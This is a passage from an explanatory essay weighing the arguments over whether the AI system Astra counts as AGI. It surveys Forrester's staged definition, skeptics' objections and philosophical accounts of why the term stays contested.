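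Forrester, a research and advisory firm, also says that Astra is AGI, but it at least used criteria that it wrote in August 2025, 13 months before the announcement. It places Astra at the first of four stages, "competent AGI", judging that Astra clearly builds tools, retains what it learns for one session, and collaborates weakly. But that stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision". This definition leaves out most of what "general" was supposed to add, because a system that works in only one domain can meet it.

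### The case that it is not, or that nobody can say

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if testers failed to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a prediction about the second stage of Legg's test, and anyone with access to the model can check it, though it would be stronger with an example. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence, according to The Next Web (2026).

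In Musser's article, Ben Goertzel objects that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do alone, though it works faster. Failing to exceed Goertzel would be a strange reason to deny that a system matches people, since a machine that could do everything he does would pass most of the definitions above. But his remark doesn't show that Astra can do everything he does, only that he hasn't seen it do more.

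Other critics reject the question of whether Astra is AGI. Rebecca Johnson calls AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem" and doesn't believe Astra has achieved it, because no definition is stable enough to judge by. Strictly, that is a reason to withhold judgment rather than to conclude that Astra falls short. Information Age reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

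Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the vagueness of the term "AGI" is useful to people who raise money with it, because it lets them promise abundance while avoiding accountability. Even if that is true of an executive's announcement, there is still a factual question about the machine, just as a drug company's advertising doesn't settle whether the drug works.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an "essentially contested" concept, which gives a deeper reason to expect the dispute to last. Such a concept both describes a thing and praises it, as "art" and "democracy" do. More facts don't end arguments about these words because people disagree about what deserves the praise. "Intelligence" fits this pattern fairly well. But two people who agree on a list of tasks and a reference group can test Astra and get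 an answer, even if they still disagree about what to call it.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a simpler explanation for why the argument became so heated in 2026. People dispute exactly where a vague destination is only when they arrive. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London can follow the signs for hours without deciding whether the outer suburbs count as London. Similarly, people in 1997 could tell that Deep Blue was not an AGI without deciding whether saved notes count as memory.

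If Irving is right, the dispute over whether Astra is AGI is modest evidence that AI has come close to what people meant by the term. It can't show how much further AI has to go. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that AGI had arrived, so the period in which people disagree about this has already lasted at least three years.
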